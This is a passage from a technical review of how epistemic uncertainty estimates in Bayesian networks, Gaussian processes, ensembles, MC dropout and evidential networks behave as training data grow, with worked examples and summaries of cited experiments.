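The choice of latent variable therefore matters. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights fix the label distribution at every input, so the entropy of a label given the weights does not depend on N. The average entropy of the prediction cannot rise when the model conditions on more data. Epistemic uncertainty about a label is the difference between these two entropies, so it cannot rise on average either, even at unfamiliar inputs. This holds for exact inference, averaged over training sets drawn from the model's own prior. If an experiment finds that epistemic uncertainty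 grows with N, possible causes include approximate inference, a wrong model, an unusual training set and settings that changed with N.

Young also uses the two-prior result to test the assumption that the training data contain no information about J. Under that assumption the mutual information cannot fall, so the test rejects the assumption if there is a significant fall. It did so in none of ten runs with the two priors above, and in all ten runs with a pair of priors that the data could distinguish. A flat curve does not prove the assumption, because a very slow decline also looks flat.

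### Was "reducible" always meant in principle?

One can object that nobody believes the definition Young refutes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, write that epistemic uncertainty can be reduced "in principle". They also ask what "reducible" means and warn that a change of context can turn one type of uncertainty into the other. Kendall and Gal report that more data explains away epistemic uncertainty, but they explicitly exclude out-of-distribution data. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that this guarantee holds only if the data sufficiently cover the input space.

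Bickford Smith and colleagues defined the reducible part of uncertainty relative to a data-collection policy before Young did. In their account, the choice of policy stops mattering in the limit of infinite data if the model is correct, updating is exact and the policy samples the whole input space densely. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) lists uncertainty from a change of domain separately from uncertainty from a finite sample.

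Young replies that anyone who says "reducible by some data" has already conceded the main point, because they then have to say which data. Young also argues that researchers still use the narrow definition in practice, whatever they say when asked. Active learning systems respond to uncertain inputs by sampling more from the same distribution. Researchers validate an estimator by showing that its output shrinks as the dataset grows. Deep evidential regression, a method that estimates uncertainty with a single network, even has this decline built into its formula. *JUCAL* (2026), for example, uses the usual wording and describes epistemic uncertainty as what collecting more samples can reduce.

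The objection is historically fair, and Young credits earlier papers with separating the source of uncertainty from whether it can be reduced. But Young is right that we cannot tell from a declining curve on familiar test inputs whether the estimator works on unfamiliar ones.

Kendall and Gal's own measurements illustrate this. They trained one network to label objects in street photographs and another to estimate distances in outdoor scenes, then tested both on indoor photographs. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout.

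| Epistemic estimate | A quarter of the training data | All the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels, street photographs | 0.00196 | 0.00136 |
| Object labels, indoor photographs | 0.0109 | 0.0118 |
| Distances, outdoor photographs | 7.73 | 2.78 |
| Distances, indoor photographs | 15.0 | 4.87 |

More data barely changed the labelling network's uncertainty estimate on unfamiliar photographs, but it cut the distance network's estimate by two thirds, slightly more than on familiar photographs. The table gives no error bars, and dropout may not follow the exact posterior, so these results don't show how much of the uncertainty was mechanism-reducible.

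### The prior determines uncertainty far from the data

In the hidden-bit example, the answer of log 2 comes entirely from the prior, which gives both values of J equal probability. Neural networks can contain many such unlearnable quantities. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) points out that the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights that multiply it never affect a training prediction. Like the unexplored directions in linear regression, these weights keep their prior distribution however large N is, provided the prior makes them independent of the other weights.

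If a test image has bright corners, the random weights on the corner pixels affect the network's output. Suppose 100 pixels that were always black in training now have a brightness of 0.5, and each weight has prior variance s². These pixels add 100 × 0.5² × s² = 25s² to the variance of the input to each first-layer neuron. The extra variance helps a detector if it makes the sampled networks disagree, but it hurts accuracy. Ordinary training with a weight penalty pushes the unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the corners. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, a Bayesian network that Izmailov and colleagues discuss classified 44% correctly, against 69% for an ordinarily trained network. On clean images, the Bayesian network was more accurate by over five percentage points.

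Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in the directions in which the training inputs do not vary. This prior improves accuracy on corrupted images but also removes some of the uncertainty that could have revealed the corruption.

Gaussian processes make the effect of the prior easier to see. The posterior variance at a new input x⋆ is

$$k(x_\star,x_\star) - k_\star^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_\star$$

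where k⋆ contains the prior covariances between x⋆ and the training inputs, and K those among the training inputs. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so its prior variance is the same everywhere. The most common example is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

whose covariance vanishes quickly beyond a few multiples of the length scale ℓ. The variance therefore returns to its prior value of 1 away from the data. If the noise variance is also 1 and every training input is at least r length scales away, N examples can lower the variance by at most Ne^(−r²). At four length scales, 10,000 examples lower it by at most 0.1%, and a million by at most 11%. It would eventually fall to zero, because functions under this prior are so smooth that their values on an interval determine them everywhere. But at larger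 distances no realistic N comes close.

### Do Bayesian networks detect novelty at all?

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference does not inherently give higher uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs. Their example is a model with only two hypotheses, g and h, that differ at every input. Once the training data rule out h, the model has no epistemic uncertainty at any input, however unfamiliar. In Young's example, by contrast, the data leave the hidden bit completely undetermined. In both cases, the uncertainty at an unfamiliar input depends on whether the hypotheses that still fit the training data disagree there.

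Squared exponential kernels have the right kind of disagreement for a detector. D'Angelo and Henning describe their uncertainty as roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training inputs. Common neural network kernels behave differently. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden ReLU layer, the prior variance at an input x with d components is

$$k(x,x) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2\|x\|^2}{d}\right)$$

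where σ_b² and σ_w² set the prior variances of the biases and weights. The variance is lowest at x = 0 and grows with the squared size of the input. An all-black image therefore starts with less uncertainty than a bright one, whether or not the training set contains anything like it.

D'Angelo and Henning computed the exact posterior of wide ReLU networks on data from two clusters and found that its uncertainty did not follow the location of the data well. They found similar patterns in finite networks when they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Networks with a cosine activation behaved much more like the squared exponential kernel. These results show that exact inference does not guarantee the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but the problems were low-dimensional, so they do not show how often detection fails on photographs.

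Good detection can also conflict with good prediction. In another experiment, D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic function with two kernels. A kernel restricted to periodic functions had an average squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential kernel, though the results varied considerably between runs. But the periodic kernel's uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range. If the function is periodic, that low uncertainty is correct, even though the inputs are new.

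### ReLU classifiers far from the data

Classifiers have a further problem because they convert logits into probabilities. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) starts from a 2019 theorem by Hein and co-workers, which shows that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor δ. The network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so once δ is large enough, the scaled input stays on one piece and the logits grow linearly with δ.

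Kristiadi and colleagues show that a Gaussian distribution over the weights can prevent this for yes-or-no labels. Far away, the logit's mean is about δm and its standard deviation is about δs, where m and s depend on the direction of the input, so their ratio approaches m/s. Every network drawn from the Gaussian eventually becomes certain of one class, but the networks may disagree about which. The confidence of the averaged prediction therefore approaches Φ(|m|/s), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below |m|/s. Using a slightly different approximation, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit stays below 1, even if only the last layer has uncertain weights.

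They do not examine how this limit changes with N. If the features are fixed and the training data explore every direction in weight space, s shrinks as 1/√N. Suppose m stays the same and m/s is 0.5 at N = 1,000:

| | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/s | 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Confidence far from the data | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.9999997 |
| Epistemic uncertainty far from the data (nats) | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.000005 |

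Adding familiar data therefore makes the classifier nearly certain about inputs that resemble nothing it has seen. Its epistemic uncertainty about these inputs falls much faster than 1/N. A larger prior variance would lower its confidence far from the training data, but also near them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed the same tendency when they trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed image features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection worsened towards the performance of a single network. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detection as familiar data accumulate. This follows if the data eventually determine all the weights that matter, as in the table, but not for the hidden bit or the unused corner pixels, where the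 posterior never contracts.

A different prior can preserve uncertainty far from the data. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig use infinitely many ReLU features to build a Gaussian process whose variance grows as δ³, and add it to the network. The logit's mean grows only as δ, so its ratio to the standard deviation falls as 1/√δ. Far enough from the data, the classifier gives every class the same probability, whatever N is. The added process has almost no variance near the training data, so training barely changes it and it barely affects predictions for familiar inputs.

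### What an ideal detector should show as N grows

A detector based on ideal epistemic uncertainty should not stay uncertain about every new input. The correct behaviour depends on what the training data imply about the answer:

| Test input | Ideal epistemic uncertainty as N grows |
|---|---|
| Familiar | falls towards zero |
| Unfamiliar, but the training data determine the answer | also falls towards zero |
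| Unfamiliar, and the training data leave the answer open | stays above zero until data from another source arrive |

Detection should therefore improve with N for the inputs in the last row. Suppose uncertainty falls from 0.1 to 0.01 nats on familiar inputs and from 0.5 to 0.4 nats on unfamiliar ones. The detector then separates the two groups better, even though uncertainty fell on both. Falling uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs is a problem only if the data still do not determine the answer and the uncertainty approaches that on familiar inputs. An engineer should also lower the alarm threshold as N grows, because a threshold of 0.45 nats would catch the unfamiliar inputs before the extra data but miss them afterwards.

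Even this ideal detector would not directly test whether an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues give the example of an airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs in the training data, all the plausible models may classify it as a cat with high confidence. Their uncertainty is only about which of the two labels applies, and neither is right. To flag the airplane, an engineer needs a model that allows for other classes or a separate test of whether the image resembles the training data.

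## Tests of the estimators where the right answer is known

An ideal detector would use exact epistemic uncertainty, but researchers can only estimate it for large networks. An estimate may fall as N grows because the uncertainty is falling or because of a side effect of training. To tell these apart, researchers test the estimators on problems simple enough that they can compute the true value.

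### Ensembles whose members all learn the average

Young tested ensembles on the hidden-bit problem with 10% label noise, where the true epistemic uncertainty at the unseen input is 0.3681 nats for every N. The networks trained on many versions of the problem, each with a new hidden bit. In each version, a network had to predict the label at input 1 from 12 labels that contained no information about the bit.

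Each ensemble had eight small networks, and Young repeated the experiment with ten ensembles. After 10 training steps, the members' disagreement was 0.231 nats. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value.

The ensemble collapsed because its members learned the task well. The label at input 1 is 0 in half of the versions and 1 in the other half, so the best prediction is 0.5, and every member converged to it. In an ensemble drawn from the exact posterior, half the members would predict 0.1 and half 0.9. Both ensembles have an average prediction of 0.5 and a total uncertainty of 0.69 nats. But the entropy split assigns all of the trained ensemble's uncertainty to noise, although more than half of it is epistemic.

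The experiment varied the number of training steps, not N, but the best prediction is 0.5 at every N, so a fully trained ensemble would show almost no disagreement however many uninformative labels it received. Young proves that disagreement collapses in the same way whenever training brings every member to a unique best prediction. This applies to networks that train across many tasks and then infer a new task from examples in their input, but not to an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset, because many different networks can fit that dataset equally well.

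### Ensembles that keep their starting weights

Young's second result covers a linear model with 60 weights and 20 noiseless training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α, and gradient descent reduces its squared error to zero.

Every gradient step changes the weights by a combination of the 20 training inputs. The part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of these inputs therefore never changes. Let x_⊥ be the part of a new input that is perpendicular to the training inputs. Then

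$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\,\|x_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{exact posterior variance} = \tau^2\,\|x_\perp\|^2$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the weights under the prior. The ensemble's variance is wrong by the factor (α/τ)². If τ is 1, starting weights with α = 0.1 give 1% of the correct variance, and α = 10 gives a hundred times too much. Young trained ensembles of 256 members with eleven values of α between 0.03 and 10. Their variances matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and they equalled the true variance only where α happened to equal τ.

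This error changes the height of the ensemble's scaling curve but not its exponent, provided that α stays fixed. Both variances contain the same factor ‖x_⊥‖², so they fall at the same rate as N grows. For inputs that point equally often in every direction, on average two thirds of each initial variance remains at N = 20 and one third at N = 40. If an engineer adjusts the initialisation for each dataset size, the exponent will be wrong too.

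The agreement ends when N reaches P. If the training inputs then span all directions, only one set of weights minimises the squared error, and every member converges to it, so the ensemble's variance is zero. If the labels are noisy, however, the exact epistemic variance is still positive and falls as 1/N. The members all fit the same noisy labels, so their disagreement does not measure how different labels would have changed the result.

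### Adding random priors and random noise

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a fix for both problems. Each ensemble member trains on labels with its own random noise added, and training pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

The parcel from the earlier example shows why this works. Let the scale's noise variance be σ² and the prior variance s². A member's estimate is the average of its N noisy readings and its prior draw, with each reading weighted by 1/σ² and the draw by 1/s². The added noise has variance σ² per reading, so the variance between members is

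$$\frac{N/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}{\left(N/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2\right)^2} = \frac{1}{N/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}$$

This is exactly the posterior variance. Osband and colleagues prove that the same holds for any linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. The prior draws give the correct spread in directions the data do not cover, and the label noise gives it in the others.

For neural networks, each ensemble member also has a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the first network so that the sum fits the data. The members then tend to agree near the training data, but their predictions differ elsewhere because their untrained networks differ.

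The proof does not extend to neural networks, and the engineer has to choose the scale of the untrained networks. In a simulated task of swinging up a pole, a small scale made the agent settle too early on doing nothing, while a large one slowed its learning. With this method the engineer chooses the prior explicitly, rather than leaving it implicit in the initialisation as in an ordinary ensemble.

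### Errors that all members share

Suppose an engineer could repeat the whole training process many times with new data. At a given input, the expected squared error of the prediction would be the sum of four parts:

$$\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar f - f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_r(\hat f)\right]}_{\text{random training}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\!\left(\mathbb{E}_r[\hat f]\right)}_{\text{choice of data}}$$

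Here f is the true function, f̂ is a trained network, and f̄ is the average of f̂ over training sets D and random seeds r. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman use this decomposition to argue that disagreement is an incomplete estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains all its members on one dataset with different seeds, so their disagreement measures only the third part.

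To test this, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman drew 20 training sets from their earlier simulation, in which one side is hard to learn and the other is noisy. They trained ten networks on each set, which let them estimate both variance terms. A ten-member deep ensemble underestimated the total variance, as did the other methods they tried, including bootstrap ensembles, which train each member on a random resample of the same dataset. Some Bayesian methods gave higher estimates when data were scarce, but they attribute this to a poor fit rather than a correct estimate of the variance.

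No resampling method can measure the squared bias, because these methods compare networks with each other and not with the true function. For example, suppose the true mean is 10 and a model estimates it with a single weight w, minimising the average squared error plus a penalty of 0.1w². With unlimited data, its estimate is 10/1.1, or about 9.1. The variance between training sets falls as 1/N, but the bias of about 0.9 remains. If the same penalty is added to the total squared error instead of the average, the bias also shrinks towards zero, and its square falls as 1/N². Whether shared bias shrinks therefore depends on how the engineer scales the regularisation.

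One objection is that a posterior's spread was only meant to express uncertainty within a given model, so bias is a fault of the model and needs its own test. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman recommend testing for bias with held-out data or expert knowledge, so the practical advice is the same under either definition. They also recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but this is not always safe, because Young's linear ensembles overestimated epistemic uncertainty whenever α exceeded τ.

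Retraining on new datasets also gives the wrong epistemic uncertainty at some inputs. In the hidden-bit problem, every new dataset would contain only input 0, so the hidden bit would not affect the predictions at input 1. Those predictions would differ only because of the training process and the uninformative labels.

### Dropout on a single weight

In a 2016 workshop paper, Ian Osband argued that Monte Carlo dropout does not approximate a posterior because its spread need not shrink with more data. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected a mistake in his derivation and confirmed the conclusion.

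One weight is enough to show the argument. A model estimates the mean of N numbers, and its output is w with probability q and 0 otherwise, because dropout sometimes switches off its only unit. If the numbers have average ȳ, training minimises

$$q\,(w - \bar y)^2 + (1-q)\,\bar y^2$$

up to a constant. The minimum is at w = ȳ, so the output has variance q(1 − q)ȳ². Neither N nor the noise in the data appears in this formula.

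Suppose the average is 10, the noise has standard deviation 1 and q is 0.8:

| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance under dropout | 16 | 16 |
| Exact posterior variance with a weak prior | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Ratio | 1,600 | 160,000 |

The estimate also depends on where the measurement scale's zero is. If the engineer subtracts 10 from every measurement, ȳ and the dropout variance both become 0, although the data are just as informative as before.

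With K weights instead of one, the dropout variance is about ȳ²(1 − q)/(qK), so it shrinks as the network grows. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a model with 500 weights on 3,200 numbers with an average of 10, switching off a fifth of the units. When they raised the standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10, the dropout variance rose from 0.058 to 0.076, while the formula gives 0.050 in both cases. The variance of the exact posterior would have risen a hundredfold, from 0.0003 to 0.03.

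The result reverses if the output layer has a bias term, which dropout never switches off. The model can then store the mean in the bias and set w to zero, which makes the dropout variance zero even at N = 1. Verdoja and Kyrki observed this in a multilayer network trained on a noisy constant function.

Osband and colleagues prove more generally that copying the whole dataset many times doesn't change the optimal dropout distribution, because the average loss stays the same. A Bayesian who treated the copies as independent examples would get a narrower posterior. They call the example somewhat contrived, and real copies add no information anyway. The proof also assumes that the weight penalty doesn't depend on N. However, the one-weight model has no penalty, so changing the penalty's strength with N would not remove the problem there.

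This can lead to bad decisions. An agent might repeatedly choose between two slot machines by drawing a random network from dropout each time and playing the machine that network predicts will pay more. Osband and colleagues prove that the agent's expected losses grow in proportion to the number of plays, because dropout keeps producing networks that rate the worse machine higher. With a reasonable approximation to the posterior, the losses grow only about logarithmically.

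*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) adds that dropout gives positive probability to only a finite set of weight values. In the one-weight model, these are 0 and ȳ. The exact posterior has a single peak near ȳ, so dropout's distribution would have the wrong shape even if its variance were correct.

### Can a better dropout rate solve the problem?

The usual reply is that engineers should fit the dropout rate to the data, which can work in the one-weight example. To match the posterior variance, the share of dropped units must be about σ²/(Nȳ²), which is 1 in 10,000 at N = 100 and falls as 1/N.

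In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall developed a way to learn the dropout rate during training. They tested it on MNIST with a network that had three hidden layers of 512 units. As the training set grew, the learned rates fell to zero in the first two hidden layers but changed relatively little in the third and in the output layer. This answers the objection that the rates don't depend on N. But the experiment had no exact posterior for comparison, so it doesn't show that the resulting uncertainty falls at the right speed. Osband and colleagues point out that the method has no guarantee about its error relative to exact inference.

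Even at a fixed dropout rate, the spread can change in a deep network, because the network can learn weights that make its output less sensitive to missing units. Kendall and Gal's dropout estimates on familiar photographs, for instance, fell when they used more data. The one-weight example proves that such a decline need not follow the posterior, so an exponent measured with dropout may describe how the network adapts to dropped units.

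### Evidential networks

Evidential networks estimate epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble or repeated runs, by outputting a distribution over possible label probabilities. To tell cats from dogs, the network outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which act like counts of cat and dog labels. The distribution gets narrower as their sum grows.

With real counts, this is ordinary Bayesian inference. If someone labels N random photographs and starts from a uniform prior, a is 1 plus the number of cats, b is 1 plus the number of dogs, and the uncertainty about the share of cats falls as 1/N. But an evidential network must output counts for each photograph, and the training data contain no correct values for them. It learns to output them by minimising a loss, typically the expected log loss plus a penalty of strength ρ on the KL divergence from the uniform prior.

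Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the counts that minimise this loss. If the true probability of "cat" for a photograph is π, they are

$$a = 1 + \frac{\pi}{\rho}, \qquad b = 1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\rho}$$

The network therefore behaves as if it had been trained on 1/ρ labels for every photograph, whatever N is, because the loss weighs the penalty against the average log loss. Bayes' rule instead weighs the prior against the sum over all examples, so the prior's influence shrinks as N grows.

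| Penalty strength ρ | Labels the network appears to have seen | Epistemic uncertainty at π = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0049 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

The scaling exponent in N is 0, and changing ρ can produce almost any level of uncertainty. The formula assumes a perfectly flexible network and unlimited data, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained evidential networks on real datasets of increasing size. Test accuracy rose, while the epistemic estimate stayed nearly constant. The aleatoric estimate also changed with ρ, although label noise does not depend on ρ.

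Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already criticised the approach in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022). They required a network's epistemic uncertainty to fall as N grows and its distribution to shrink to a single point in the limit, and concluded that evidential losses do not achieve this. Shen and colleagues identify an error in those proofs, which set the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to 0 instead of minus infinity. Their own derivation doesn't rely on that step, so the conclusion that the uncertainty doesn't vanish still holds for the losses they cover.

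Removing the penalty creates the opposite problem. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that one optimum is then a distribution concentrated at a single point, with no epistemic uncertainty at any N. This fits the formula above, in which the counts grow without limit as ρ approaches zero. Some evidential methods use a different loss that depends only on the average prediction. Counts of 1 and 1 then give the same loss as 100 and 100, because both predict "cat" with probability 0.5. Without a penalty, the counts these methods learn therefore depend on chance.

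Jürgens and colleagues tested both kinds of loss on simulated yes-or-no labels with N = 100, 500 and 1,000. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on 100 fresh training sets and recorded how much the predictions varied. With the first loss and no penalty, the evidential network's interval shrank almost to zero. Adding a penalty widened the interval, but it still differed substantially from the variation between the ordinary networks' predictions, especially where there were no training inputs. With the second loss and no penalty, repeated runs on the same 1,000 examples gave very different counts.

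Deep evidential regression has the same problem. Its formula makes uncertainty fall as a count grows, but the network predicts that count, and nothing requires it to increase with N.

Defenders of evidential methods can reply that many tasks require only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty, which an error in the overall level of uncertainty does not affect. Jürgens and colleagues accept that this may explain the good results reported for evidential methods. More recently, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared methods for deciding which predictions a classifier should withhold on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The two evidential methods they tested did worse than a single ordinary network.

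Shen and colleagues propose a repair that uses an ensemble. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their experiments, this removed the main faults of the epistemic estimate. The final network takes little compute to run, but the engineer has to train the ensemble first, and any bias that its members share remains.

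### Comparisons with long sampling runs

For networks too complex for an exact formula, the best available reference is a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to move efficiently through weight space. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports such runs for modern network designs. Deep ensembles and samplers that need less compute were often accurate, but their predictive distributions differed from those of the long runs. Deep ensembles matched the long runs about as closely as a standard sampler that adds noise to ordinary training steps, and more closely than standard variational inference.

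This supports using deep ensembles for prediction, but it is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty because the comparison only covers averaged predictions. Two methods can agree on the average while their members disagree by very different amounts. For example, Young's collapsed ensemble had exactly the right average.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the spread of dropout's predictions with that of a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They trained on 15, 50 and 150 points from a smooth curve, leaving a gap in the middle. The intervals of both Bayesian models widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout interval had roughly the same width everywhere at all three values of N. When the researchers combined dropout networks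 trained from different starting weights, the interval widened in the gap because the networks disagreed more there.

The references were imperfect. When the noise increased from 0.05 to 0.2, the Gaussian process became more uncertain near the data, but the sampled network hardly changed. The sampled network also had a different prior from the dropout network, because it used tanh units rather than ReLU units. These differences make it hard to say how wide the dropout interval should have been at each point, but they matter less for its failure to widen in the gap, where both references agreed.

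### How the estimates change with N

The table covers the cases above in which a formula gives the estimator's behaviour, assuming that training reaches its optimum.

| Estimator and test | What it does as N grows | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained across many hidden-bit problems | stays near 0, while the true value stays at 0.3681 nats | every member learns the same averaged prediction |
| Ordinary ensemble, linear model, N below P, no label noise | falls at the correct rate, but is wrong by the factor (α/τ)² | unexplored directions keep their starting weights |
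| Ordinary ensemble, linear model, N above P, noisy labels | is 0, while the true value falls as 1/N | all members fit the same labels and reach the same weights |
| Ensemble with random priors and label noise, linear model | matches the exact posterior | the added randomness has the same variance as the prior and the noise |
| Dropout at a fixed rate, one weight | stays constant, while the true value falls as 1/N | the spread depends on the dropout rate and the mean |
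| The same dropout model with a bias term | is 0 at every N | the model stores the mean where dropout has no effect |
| Evidential network with a fixed penalty | stays constant, while the true value falls towards 0 | the penalty sets the number of labels the network appears to have seen |
| Evidential network without a penalty | is 0 or arbitrary, depending on the loss | the loss rewards a single point or leaves the width undetermined |

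## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large image classifier, so experiments on real photographs mostly show how estimates of epistemic uncertainty change with N, not how the true uncertainty does. Rosso and colleagues made the broadest set of measurements, which they released in June 2025 and revised in February 2026.

Researchers retrained classifiers on growing subsets of three image collections and fitted a line to the average uncertainty on logarithmic axes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training photographs. ImageNet-32 has 1.28 million photographs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, in 1,000 classes.

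| Images | Network | Estimator | Training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | WideResNets | dropout at several fixed rates, including 0.2 and 0.5 | 25% to 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets | deep ensembles of 5 and 10 | 25% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Markov chain Monte Carlo on the first one or two layers | 25% to 100% |
| ImageNet-32 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | dropout at a fixed rate of 0.5 | nine subsets |
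| ImageNet-32 | ResNet-18 | Markov chain Monte Carlo on the first one or two layers | four subsets |
| ImageNet-32 | small vision transformer | dropout at a fixed rate of 0.1 | 250,000 to 1.2 million |

A WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels in each layer. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, here 64 squares of 4 × 4 pixels, and learns how they relate to each other.

### Results for image classifiers

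In a poster for a Copenhagen workshop in December 2025, Rosso and colleagues report that epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-100 fell roughly as a power law in N with all three kinds of estimator. It fell fastest with deep ensembles, whose members became more alike as N grew. With dropout, epistemic uncertainty fell more slowly than aleatoric uncertainty, so its share of total uncertainty increased with N.

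The curves from dropout, ensembles and Markov chain Monte Carlo have different slopes. If all three estimators tracked the same posterior, their curves might differ in height but should have the same slope, so at least some of them don't measure how fast the posterior contracts. The Markov chain runs also freeze most of the network, which leaves out any uncertainty about the frozen layers.

Rosso and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of architecture, estimator and hyperparameters affects the exponents "in unpredictable ways", and that their theory doesn't predict the exponents' values.

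Training schedules are one source of this dependence. The ImageNet-32 ResNets used a fixed learning rate of 0.001, while the vision transformer used cosine annealing, which gradually lowers the learning rate towards zero. A difference in slope between these runs could therefore come from the schedule, the dropout rate or the architecture.

The amount of training also changes with N. The vision transformer was trained for 200 passes over each subset, so at a fixed batch size its weights were updated 4.8 times as often in the run on 1.2 million images as in the run on 250,000. In Young's hidden-bit experiment, extra training steps alone made an ensemble's disagreement collapse. A sweep with a constant number of updates would help separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training, although the networks would then make fewer passes over the larger subsets.

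Variational inference can depend on N even more directly. Rosso and colleagues also used IVON, an optimiser that learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights. IVON makes the variance of each weight inversely proportional to a setting called the effective sample size, and their configuration sets this to 1,281,167, the size of the full ImageNet training set. Anyone who varies N has to reduce this setting for smaller subsets, or the distribution will be too narrow at small N and the curve too flat.

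### Aleatoric uncertainty that falls with more data

True aleatoric uncertainty does not depend on N, but on CIFAR-100 the aleatoric estimate fell as N grew, and it fell faster than the epistemic estimate. Wimmer and colleagues had already seen aleatoric estimates fall on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This can make the epistemic exponent too small. Suppose an estimator gives the following values, and the true label noise is 0.3 nats:

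| In nats | N = 12,500 | N = 50,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Estimated aleatoric part | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Estimated epistemic part | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Total minus the true label noise | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The estimated epistemic part falls slowly only because the split counts as noise most of the uncertainty caused by a lack of data. On logarithmic axes, the part that more data could remove has a slope more than three times as steep. These numbers are invented. We can't correct the measured slopes in this way because nobody knows the true label noise of CIFAR-100.

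On ImageNet-32 the aleatoric estimate did not fall. Rosso and colleagues attribute this to noise inherent in the data, which is plausible because many of the 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart at 32 × 32 pixels. But a network too small for the task would also make uncertain predictions however much data it was trained on, and the entropy split would classify that uncertainty as aleatoric too.

### Epistemic uncertainty that rises with more data

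When Rosso and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with dropout on CIFAR-100, epistemic uncertainty rose with N, the opposite of the usual trend. At each step, SAM finds a small change to the weights that sharply increases the loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

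They attribute the rise to flatter minima, which they say preserve diversity among the functions the network can compute. This could explain why SAM gives more epistemic uncertainty than ordinary training at a given N, but not why the uncertainty grows with N. Under exact Bayesian inference, epistemic uncertainty can't grow on average if the model is correct and its weights determine the label distribution. The rise therefore probably comes from the estimator, the training procedure or a model that doesn't fit the data.

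One possible cause is that the networks become more confident. If two dropout runs give "cat" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, their mutual information is 0.005 nats. If more data makes the network's logits about seven times larger, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, and the mutual information rises to 0.19 nats. The runs favored different classes in both cases, but the disagreement adds little mutual information when the probabilities are close to 0.5. Plotting the disagreement in logits relative to their average size would test this explanation.

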